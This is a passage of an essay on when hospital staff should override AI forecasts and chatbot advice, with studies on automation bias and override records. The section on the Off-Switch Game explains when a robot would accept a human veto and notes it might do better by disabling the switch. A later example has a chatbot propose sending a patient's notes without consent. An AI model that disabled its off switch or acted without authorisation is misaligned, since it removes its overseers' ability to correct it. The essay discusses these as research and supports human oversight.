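Only the last claim needs checking, because it could change the decision. The patient's risk is 7.5% if he has collected his medicine and 40% if he hasn't, and the threshold for keeping him in hospital is 14.3%. She rings the pharmacist, who says the patient last collected any medicine in the spring. The chatbot's answer had treated the prescriptions in his notes as medicine he had collected. She should keep him in hospital. If the pharmacist had confirmed the claim, sending him home would have been right, even if the answer had been badly written.

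If an answer cites a source for an important claim, the user should open the link and check that the page supports it. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure doesn't verify the claim, because its reply may repeat the same mistake.

Splitting an argument into claims also shows how they support the conclusion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. If a conclusion depends on three such claims all being true, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be true only 53% of the time. If any one of the three would be enough alone, at least one will be true 99% of the time. Both arguments may read equally well, and the first may seem more rigorous because each step leads to the next.

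Checking an answer's claims has limits, because they may all be true and still not justify its conclusion. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper on Goldman's problem, calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle an issue for themselves, because experts are much better trained. The nurse avoids this difficulty only because the hospital's records show how much the medicine matters. Without them, she could reject an argument that depended on a false claim, but she couldn't safely accept one just because its claims were true. She would have to rely instead on how often the chatbot had been right about similar patients.

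A list of claims also won't reveal what the answer left out. Every sentence in the answer may be accurate, yet it may never mention that the outpatient clinic has closed. Asking the chatbot to argue the opposite case in a new session may bring out the omission if the chatbot has the information. If it doesn't, the ward has to supply it.

### The colleague's speech

The ward can treat the colleague's case for overriding the system in the same way, except that staff should mark the claims that are new to the system rather than to them. All of his claims come from the chart, so there is nothing to verify and the ward should keep the system's estimate. If he had mentioned in passing that the patient's brother had asked for the spare keys back and the patient now had nowhere to live, the ward should have stopped him and rung the brother to check.

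A person's fluency can be better evidence than a chatbot's, as it was with the junior doctors. But if the colleague is eloquent about every patient, the ward learns nothing from his eloquence about this one, just as it would learn nothing from his certainty if he were always certain. If he sends his case in writing, he may have had a chatbot draft it, and then the quality of the prose is weak evidence even of how well he understands the patient.

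The nurse may be much less articulate and say only "His carer moved out on Tuesday", but that fact has a likelihood ratio of 3.1 however she phrases it.

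## Reasons to override that need no new evidence about the outcome

The nurse's news matters because it changes the forecast, but people can also have good reason to override a system without knowing anything new about whether the patient will relapse. The system may have used another patient's blood test, or forecast something other than what the ward needs to know. The patient may want to go home whatever the risk. These reasons don't require a likelihood ratio, but each still has to be tested in some way. Otherwise, the senior doctor could call his hunch "context" to avoid working out how much it should change the forecast.

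### Faulty inputs

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored calls from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another call. The score helped staff decide which calls to investigate. If the risk of removal scored 18 or more, the tool flagged the call, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. But some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed the wrong score for some families.

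*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

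Staff were less good at spotting false alarms. Except at the highest scores, it wasn't clear that they investigated a smaller share of the calls whose scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake. A reanalysis by the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), included only 41 mistaken flags, so that difference could easily be due to chance. There were also hints in the reanalysis that mistaken flags led staff to investigate families who didn't need investigating.

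The study doesn't show that staff noticed the fault. They saw the score without its inputs, but they could look up the family's correct history in the county's records, as they had done before the tool was introduced. Someone who read the history and ignored the score would have corrected its errors just as well. Staff didn't ignore the score completely, since they investigated 71% of the highest-risk calls with the tool, up from 58% before. The errors also weren't random, so the families with low scores may have differed from the rest in ways that staff could hear on the phone.

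On the ward, the best test of a suspected fault is to correct the entry and run the system again. If the system counted no earlier admissions for a patient who has had four, the correction might change the estimate to 15%, or only to 5.2%. In the second case, the fault was real but isn't a reason to override. If the system can't be run again, staff have to judge how much the entry could matter. A wrong age could make the score useless, while a wrong postcode may hardly affect it.

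### Patients unlike those in the data

A model will usually score a patient unlike anyone in its data, and the score will look like any other. *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* gives the example of a 70-year-old patient when the developers had no data on anyone that old.

Conditions can also change so that they no longer match the data a model was trained on. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination would greatly overestimate the risk of death afterwards. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that a widely used sepsis alert had to be switched off during the pandemic because it couldn't adapt to the changing mix of patients.

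A user can't detect this from the score, so the hospital should display the ages, diagnoses, places and dates covered by the data that the developers used to build and test the system. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists other changes worth checking, including new testing protocols and ways of recording diagnoses. Nobody on the ward can inspect a chatbot's training data, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone has tested the chatbot on patients like this one.

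The data may also be sparse for a combination of traits. They may include many patients over 80 and many with this diagnosis, but only twelve with both. If none of the twelve relapsed, the true rate for such patients could still plausibly be as high as 22%.

Every patient differs from those in the data in some way, so a difference is a reason to override only if it could plausibly affect the outcome. The doctor doesn't need to prove that it does, because her reason for overriding is that nobody has checked. But the difference doesn't show which way the forecast is wrong, or that her own forecast is better. If she has never treated such a patient either, she should ask someone who has.

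### A forecast of the wrong thing

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan and Coston, 2023) points out that people usually think about what a decision is for, while a model predicts whatever somebody has recorded. The two can differ a great deal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for extra help. The software predicted the cost of patients' care rather than their health needs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less, and they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

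The software's cost forecasts were well calibrated for both groups, according to Mullainathan's *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, so checking them against actual costs would not have revealed the bias. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and greatly reduced it by having the software predict a mixture of cost and health.

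The ward's 5% could have a similar flaw. Suppose "relapse" in the hospital's data means readmission to this hospital, and the patient is about to move in with his brother 200 miles away. He could relapse next week and not be counted. A nurse could point out that the 5% doesn't measure the risk the ward is asking about, without claiming that he is more likely to relapse than other patients.

Even an accurate forecast of relapse may not show who should stay. Suppose one patient has a 30% risk of relapse if he goes home now and 28% if he stays another week, while for another patient the risks are 15% and 5%. If there is only one bed, the second patient should have it because staying lowers his risk more, even though the first is more likely to relapse.

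Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, think child-protection workers may have made this kind of distinction. In a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases in an American county, teams could see a score for each child's risk of removal from home within two years, but only for a randomly chosen set of the reported families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families. Yet teams with the score didn't investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to recent changes in the family, and Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers also considered where a visit would do most good. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but Grimon and Mills's estimates suggest that the algorithm would have done worse alone than the workers did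 with its help.

If the target is wrong for every patient, the hospital should change the target or use a different system, because overriding one case at a time helps only the patients whose nurse notices the problem.

### What the patient wants

Suppose the patient's risk of relapse really is 20%. The hospital considers a relapse six times as bad as an unnecessary night on the ward, so by its standard he should stay. But he hates the ward and thinks a relapse would be only twice as bad. For him, staying makes sense only if the risk is above 33%, so he can accept the forecast and still reasonably go home.

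This suggests testing any appeal to values by asking whether you would still disagree if you were sure the forecast was right. The patient would, but the senior doctor probably wouldn't, because he disputes the 5% figure itself. It also matters whose values they are. A doctor may be more cautious than his patient, but the patient has to live with most of the consequences. If some of them fall on the patient's children, their interests count too.

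Doctors disagree about such choices too. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 doctors and 12 language models 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge him. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. When asked each question ten times, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases, and its answers didn't vary more when the doctors were divided. So a chatbot that always recommends discharge may be consistently applying one set of priorities to a question with no single right answer. Most of the models' priorities were within the range of the doctors', but a hospital that relied on one model would apply that model's priorities to every patient.

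Telling the chatbot what the patient wants may not be enough. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026), a small pilot, tested four models on two cases with patients' preferences added. All four models acknowledged the preferences every time, but on average they moved their recommendations by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. The models scored their own recommendations, and newer ones may respond differently. Still, the nurse shouldn't take "I have considered his wishes" as proof that they affected the recommendation. She can open a new session, state the opposite preference and see whether the recommendation changes.

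### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine should let a person stop it. In the model, a robot is designed to do whatever is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what she wants. It is considering an action whose value to her, *U*, may be negative. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The table shows what she gets in each case.

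| Robot's choice | If she would stop it | If she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

If a person always knows what is good for her, the robot's waiting for her decision is never worse than its other choices, because she stops only the actions that would have harmed her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action could, as far as the robot can tell, either help or harm her.

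Suppose a hospital's software could discharge patients by itself. Compared with staying, going home today is worth 4 units to patients who hate the ward and −6 to those who would be frightened at home. If the software puts the chance that this patient hates the ward at 75%, discharging him without asking is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 on average. If it asks him and follows his answer, the average is 0.75 × 4 = 3 when he always answers correctly, and 3 − 4.5*e* when he gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Asking is therefore better as long as he is wrong less than a third of the time.

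| Chance that he hates the ward | Value of not asking | Value of asking if he is never wrong | Asking is better if he is wrong less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7% of the time |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | Never better |

The value of a veto therefore depends on how uncertain the machine is and how reliable the person is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

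*V* = *kσ*² − *c*|*μ*|.

Here *c* is the chance that the person reverses what the robot would otherwise have done, and *k* measures how strongly her permission depends on *U*. The first term is what she gains because her reversals depend on *U*, and the second is what she would lose if they were random. When the robot is certain, *σ*² is zero, and any chance of a mistaken reversal makes waiting worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if people are imperfectly rational, a machine must have some uncertainty to leave its off switch working.

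Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. Most patients are much more reliable than a toddler about whether they want to go home, though they may be poor judges of their own risk of relapse. A patient's veto is therefore most useful when the question is what he wants. The danger is a system that is too confident in its estimate of what that is. Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless at choosing what to propose. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could get this information another way, it might do better by disabling the switch first.

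### Actions nobody has authorised

In the game, a veto matters only for its results, so a person who was often wrong would lose it. But some refusals don't depend on results. Suppose a chatbot that drafts discharge letters proposes to email the patient's notes to his sister so that she can replace the carer. This might well help him, but if he hasn't agreed, the nurse can refuse to send them without predicting any harm.

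She can test whether authority is her reason by asking whether she would still refuse if she knew the email would turn out well. If she would send it, her objection is a forecast and she should defend it as one. If she would still refuse, she should ask the patient for permission, because her refusal leaves him with nobody to look after him.

Rules about authority can also forbid an override. In Allegheny County, staff had to investigate calls about bodily injury or sexual abuse, however low the score. They couldn't dismiss a flagged call without a supervisor's approval, even if they were sure the flag was wrong. Similarly, if the patient is free to leave, being certain doesn't give the senior doctor the right to keep him there.

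### When "context" is a hunch

Anyone can claim that a system has missed the context or doesn't reflect the ward's values. Some of the bail judges might have made similar claims, but a difference in aims didn't seem to explain why most of them did worse than the algorithm. The ward should therefore ask anyone who overrides for one of these reasons to state specifically what the system missed or which value it doesn't reflect.

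| Reason for overriding | What the person has to say |
|---|---|
| Faulty input | Which entry is wrong, and where the correct value is recorded |
| Outside the range | Which limit the case exceeds, and how that could affect the outcome |
| Wrong target | What the system predicts, what the decision needs, and how they differ here |
| Values | Whose preference it is, and what risk or cost that person would accept for it |
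| Authority | Which permission is missing, and who could give it |

The senior doctor might say that he is being cautious, which is a claim about values. At a risk of 5%, keeping the patient makes sense only if a relapse is at least 19 times as bad as a needless night in hospital. If he believes that, he should want to keep every similar patient with a score of 5% or more. If he would send the next such patient home, caution isn't his reason, and he still has to explain what is different about this one.

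## Why people follow the AI when they hold evidence against it

The senior doctor wants to override the system without a good reason. People also make the opposite mistake and follow a recommendation when they have good reason not to. Suppose the nurse has learned that the patient spent a month in another hospital. The system's data don't include that stay, which puts his risk at 24%, well above the 14.3% threshold. The nurse sees the system's 5% estimate on the screen, decides it is probably right anyway, and signs the discharge papers.

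*Automation bias* is following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. If a doctor follows a usually reliable system and nothing suggests it is wrong in that case, a resulting error is bad luck rather than automation bias.

### Doctors with wrong advice in front of them

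*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a written case from a trial in Pakistan in which researchers planted an error in the AI's advice. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a different disease, and cited a muscle test that the doctors had never been given.

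*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the answers critically. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20.

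If the gap came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from the AI helping the second group rather than harming the first. The course wasn't enough, but since everyone took it, the trial can't show whether it helped.

An older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did measure how people performed without AI. According to Physician's Weekly, 457 American clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure, first in two cases without AI, then in three with a standard model's predictions and three with systematically biased ones. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*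 (2023). Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to prevent this drop in accuracy, much as persuasive explanations did little to help readers spot wrong answers.

On those figures, the AI would still help on balance if fewer than about 28% of its predictions were biased. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and a hospital would need its own numbers, but the calculation explains why people can get into the habit of following the AI. Doing so usually helps, though it does harm in the few cases where they had the means to know better.

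Experience gives some protection against following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

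A warning about the specific case may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. Other models may catch planted errors more easily than a chatbot's own errors, which they may share if they were trained on similar text.

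Doctors may be less suggestible in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and those who didn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial didn't test automation bias because it didn't deliberately include wrong advice from the chatbot.

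### When patients' recoveries contradict the label

In those experiments, the evidence against the AI was in the case itself. Doctors can also learn that a system is wrong by noticing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

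The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

The labels survived because physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, which made the labels seem right. A physician who treated patients at those average rates would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with 14 of the others. The fair comparison is among patients who took the drug, and 70% of them recovered in both groups.

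In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, though the correct rating for both was zero. They had treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients, so on average they saw only six or seven who didn't take the drug. Some may have reported how many treated patients got better, without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

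Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. This seems fair for the useless drug, but may be a little harsh for the labels, because 60 patients are not many. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the true recovery rates could differ by nearly 30 percentage points even if the observed rates were identical. Physicians couldn't have been sure the labels were wrong, but they could have found out more by treating both groups alike, and most didn't. They also had no patient histories, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated.

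### Does it help to decide first?

People are often advised to form their own view before looking at the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to an answer first, can reduce overreliance on AI. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues gave this advice a hard test in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026).

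In one study, 48 participants (18 final-year medical students and 30 doctors) classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. All of them were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It was actually right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then revise it. The others saw the AI's answer first.

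Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every recommendation was wrong. In the last block, participants who had decided first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. Their first answers had not become less accurate, but some participants then switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

With only 24 people in each group, the true gap in the last block could plausibly be anywhere from 27 points to slightly below zero. The trial is therefore weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it shows that people can form a sound view and then abandon it. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse. Those who decided first lost confidence in their first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI.

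Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question themselves rather than the AI. If so, the participants had a sensible reason to follow it. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own and believes the 96% figure. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's, she should expect it to be right in 86% of their disagreements, so she should switch to its answer each time.

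She should have been alarmed by how often she and the AI disagreed. She would expect about two disagreements in ten recordings, but in the last block she would have had about eight. If the AI were still 96% accurate and she were still 80% accurate, that many would come up about once in 5,500 blocks. Either she or the AI had clearly changed, and a few recordings with known diagnoses would have shown which. She can count disagreements only if she has recorded her own answers first, so recording them is useful even if it doesn't make her any better at sticking to them.

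Several things might explain why the earlier result didn't carry over. People can rely on an AI less without becoming more accurate if they also reject some of its good advice. A doctor listening to a heart sound either hears a murmur or doesn't, and has no separate fact to weigh against a supposedly excellent system that disagrees. The AI in this trial also performed well at first and failed only later. These are guesses, and with so few participants, chance could also be part of the explanation.

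Another 2026 trial, by Everett and colleagues, compared the two orders in 70 American physicians working through written cases with an AI. According to Bihorac, reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a smaller analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it went first. So a doctor should write down her view but keep it from the AI until it has answered, because otherwise the AI may do little more than repeat it.

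### When being wrong alone costs more

The nurse might also sign the papers while believing they are a mistake. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models someone who suffers an extra loss when she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The loss might come from an audit, a complaint or just feeling worse about a mistake she could have avoided by following the recommendation.

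To the ward's costs of 1 for a needless night and 6 for a missed relapse, add an extra loss of Δ that the nurse alone bears if she keeps the patient against advice and he would have been fine. She will then keep him only if the risk is above

(1 + Δ) / (7 + Δ).

With no extra loss, the threshold is the usual 14.3%. If Δ is 2, it rises to 33%, and the likelihood ratio she needs to override the system's 5% rises from 3.2 to 9.5. The nurse understands her information about the other hospital and still correctly believes the risk is 24%, but she sends him home because that is below 33%. Excluding her own worries, discharging him has an average loss of 1.44, compared with 0.76 for keeping him.

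In the model, a deterrent of this kind always makes decisions worse because the decision-makers use their information correctly. Discouraging overrides may not help even where people override badly, as most of the bail judges did, because it deters people who are unsure, and they aren't necessarily the ones who are wrong. For example, a threshold of 33% stops the nurse, who has a sensible estimate of 24%, but not the senior doctor, who is certain that the patient will relapse.

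McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system should sometimes withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low, so that people have no recommendation to defy. People lose some information this way, but in borderline cases they can gain more by using what they know.

### Cover and blame

Albright's study of bail decisions suggests that lenient recommendations swayed judges by reducing their liability for mistakes. An earlier version of the study calls this "reputational cover" for visible errors such as a violent rearrest.

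Albright could observe the judges' decisions but not their fears, so the results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. If following a recommendation protects judges from blame, departing from it leaves them more exposed. But this protection may have brought their decisions closer to what the law requires if they had been detaining people mainly because a release that goes wrong makes the news and a needless detention doesn't.

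Doctors also have some reason to worry about being held liable if they disagree with an AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, who gave mock jurors simulated malpractice cases. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. When the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, 78.7% did. Jurors were less likely to find against the radiologist when the AI had also missed the problem, or when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

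The AI was right in both cases, so the results measure the penalty for departing from good advice. They don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed bad advice, and a doctor would need both figures to know which choice is legally safer. A real court may also decide differently from mock jurors, and there are few precedents so far. Bernstein and colleagues separately found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, so doctors have a legal reason to do it as well as a medical one.

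People have more reason to fear blame for discharging a patient than for keeping one in hospital. Hardly anyone sues over an extra night in hospital, while a relapse at home may lead to an inquiry. The nurse who wants to keep the patient probably worries most about a manager who wants the bed. A doctor who wants to discharge someone against the system's advice may therefore keep the patient in despite excellent evidence that he would be fine.

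### Telling weak evidence from fear

Weak evidence and fear of blame can both lead the nurse to follow the system and discharge the patient, but they affect different parts of her decision. Weak evidence keeps her estimate of the risk below the threshold for overriding the system, and fear of blame raises the threshold itself. She should therefore write down her estimate before she decides. If she puts the risk at 8%, her evidence is too weak and she is right to follow the system. If she puts it at 24% and still chooses discharge, she has enough evidence about the patient, and something else, such as fear of blame, is keeping her from overriding the system.

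She can also imagine the screen showing 5% without the word "discharge" next to it. The recommendation adds no information about the patient beyond the 5%, so removing it shouldn't change her decision. If she would keep him in hospital when shown only the number, but discharge him when shown the recommendation too, she is reacting to the prospect of going against the system.

It also helps to ask what would make her comfortable overriding the AI. If she wants the other hospital to confirm the dates of the patient's stay, she doubts the evidence, and a phone call can settle that. But if she wants a signature from a consultant who knows no more about him than she does, she wants protection from blame.

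The nurse may instead have begun to doubt herself, as the participants who judged heart sounds did. They had some reason to, because the AI was judging the same recordings. But the nurse's system has never had data on the stay in the other hospital, so its 5% is no evidence that she is wrong about it.

If she is afraid of blame, the fear may be reasonable, since she could get into trouble. But her fear doesn't make the patient any safer at home. It is a problem for whoever runs the ward, who can share responsibility for the decision with her.

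## Writing an override rule and testing whether it works

Whoever runs the ward can reduce that risk for the nurse by deciding in advance which reasons justify overriding the system. If she then overrides for one of those reasons, she has followed the ward's rule, even if the patient would have been fine at home. The ward also needs a written record of each override to find out whether the rule works.

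### A one-page record

Suppose the nurse has learned that the carer has gone and that the patient last collected his medicine in the spring. Her record could look like this.

| Entry | What she writes |
|---|---|
| System's advice | Discharge, 5% risk of relapse (Thursday 10:15, current version of the model) |
| Fact relied on | Carer moved out on Tuesday (I rang her). No medicine collected since the spring (pharmacist). |
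| Did the system have it? | No. Neither is on the list of inputs. |
| Expected effect | Raises the risk to about 40% |
| Ground, if no new fact | None needed |
| Decision, and who made it | Keep him in until Friday noon. Ward consultant, on my advice. |
| Outcome to check | Relapse within the period the system forecasts |

The expected effect should be a number, because "raises the risk" describes almost any bad news. The ward can compare 40% with the 14.3% threshold, and the hospital can check later whether staff tend to exaggerate. If the advice came from a chatbot, she should attach the question and the answer, since a different question might have produced different advice.

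The senior doctor has no new fact, so he has to choose a reason for overriding from a list: a faulty input, a patient outside the system's range, a wrong target, values, authority, or "I read the same evidence differently". The list needs the last option because a doctor who can't admit that he disagrees will choose one of the others. If disagreement is his only reason, the default stands unless the hospital has measured how reliable his hunches are.

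Staff should also fill in a shorter version of the form for a random one in ten of the cases where they follow the recommendation. Otherwise the hospital won't learn how often staff knew a patient had no carer but still sent the patient home.

### Fixed reasons or free text

Hospitals have long asked doctors why they override drug-safety alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software checks it against patient data such as allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and displays a warning if it finds a problem. The doctor can usually override the warning and give a reason. These alerts follow fixed rules and don't forecast anything, but there are millions of overrides to learn from.

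Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at one American teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73.3% of the warnings about allergies, duplicate drugs and interactions between drugs. They overrode 46.2% of alerts across all six types in the study, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020). Reviewers who read a sample of the patients' charts judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely. The table's figure for interactions comes from the review by Poly, Islam and colleagues.

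| What the alert was about | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Switching to a drug on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 62% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% |

A hospital that knew only the 60% figure might let doctors override every type of alert, including the kidney warnings, which they were nearly always wrong to override. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere because they come from one hospital with an older, home-built system, as AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) points out.

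"Appropriate" here means that reviewers agreed with the doctor, not that the patient did well. Appropriate overrides do seem to go with better outcomes, though. In one intensive-care study in Poly and colleagues' review, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. That comparison is fair only if the reviewers judged each override without knowing how the patient fared.

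The doctors in Nanji and colleagues' study could give reasons such as that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, that two similar drugs were intended, or that they would monitor the patient. The first is much like the broken leg, a fact about this patient that outweighs a general warning. The last is a promise, and it accounted for 44% of the overrides of interaction alerts sampled in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), a study of primary care. But the software rarely lets a doctor order the monitoring from the same screen, according to *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019), so it is easy to forget. If an override on the ward is safe only because someone will ring the patient on Monday, the record should name that person.

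Wright and colleagues collected the fixed override reasons offered at ten American sites and found 177 of them. One site offered 100. Seven sites included reasons unrelated to drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". Doctors chose irrelevant reasons nearly 85,000 times, and some were presumably choosing whatever would close the window.

Free text has the same problem. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors typed a reason in only 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Choices from the list were little more informative. For 38% of overrides, doctors chose the option for giving no reason, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which is true of any override by a physician.

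The ward should therefore keep its list of grounds short and leave out any that would fit every case. It should ask staff to type an explanation only where a list can't help, mainly for the new fact and how they know it. Somebody also has to read the records. If staff see that a fact they keep reporting never reaches the people who maintain the model, they will soon start typing filler like "CCCC" too.

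Sometimes the records will show that the alert is at fault. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a hospital where users overrode every kidney alert in a newly installed system. Alerts that everyone overrides don't protect patients, so the hospital should rewrite them or switch them off.

### When to ask for a second reader

Every extra step makes people less willing to override, even when they have good reasons. Suppose the nurse finds filling in a long form and getting a colleague to sign it half as bad as a needless night in hospital for the patient. Her average loss from keeping the patient is then (1 − *p*) + 0.5, while her average loss from discharging him is still 6*p*. She will keep him only if the risk is above 1.5/7, or 21%, although the ward wants her to keep him whenever it is above 14.3%. The extra steps raise the likelihood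 ratio she needs from 3.2 to 5.2.

When a nurse has no new fact, it is worth the effort to have a colleague read the chart independently, because two independent readings can justify an override that a single reading can't. If the nurse does have a new fact, the colleague should spend the time checking it instead.

High stakes are also a reason to use a second reader, but not in themselves a reason to defer to the system. If a needless night and a missed relapse both became ten times as harmful, the threshold would stay at 14.3%, because it depends only on the ratio of the two harms. But avoiding a mistake would be worth ten times as much, so the ward should be willing to spend up to ten times as much on checking.

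Reversibility matters because it gives people time to learn more. If the ward keeps the patient tonight, it can still discharge him tomorrow, but if it sends him home, he may relapse before anyone can bring him back. So the ward can let the nurse hold a patient for a few hours based on a fact she hasn't fully checked, and ask for a second reader before anyone discharges a patient against the system's advice. A temporary override should have an end time, like the Friday noon in the nurse's record, so that "one more night" doesn't turn into a week without anyone deciding that it should.

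### When there is no time

Nobody can fill in a form or find a second reader when a decision has to be made in seconds. Aviation has a rule for such decisions, and it became much clearer after an accident.

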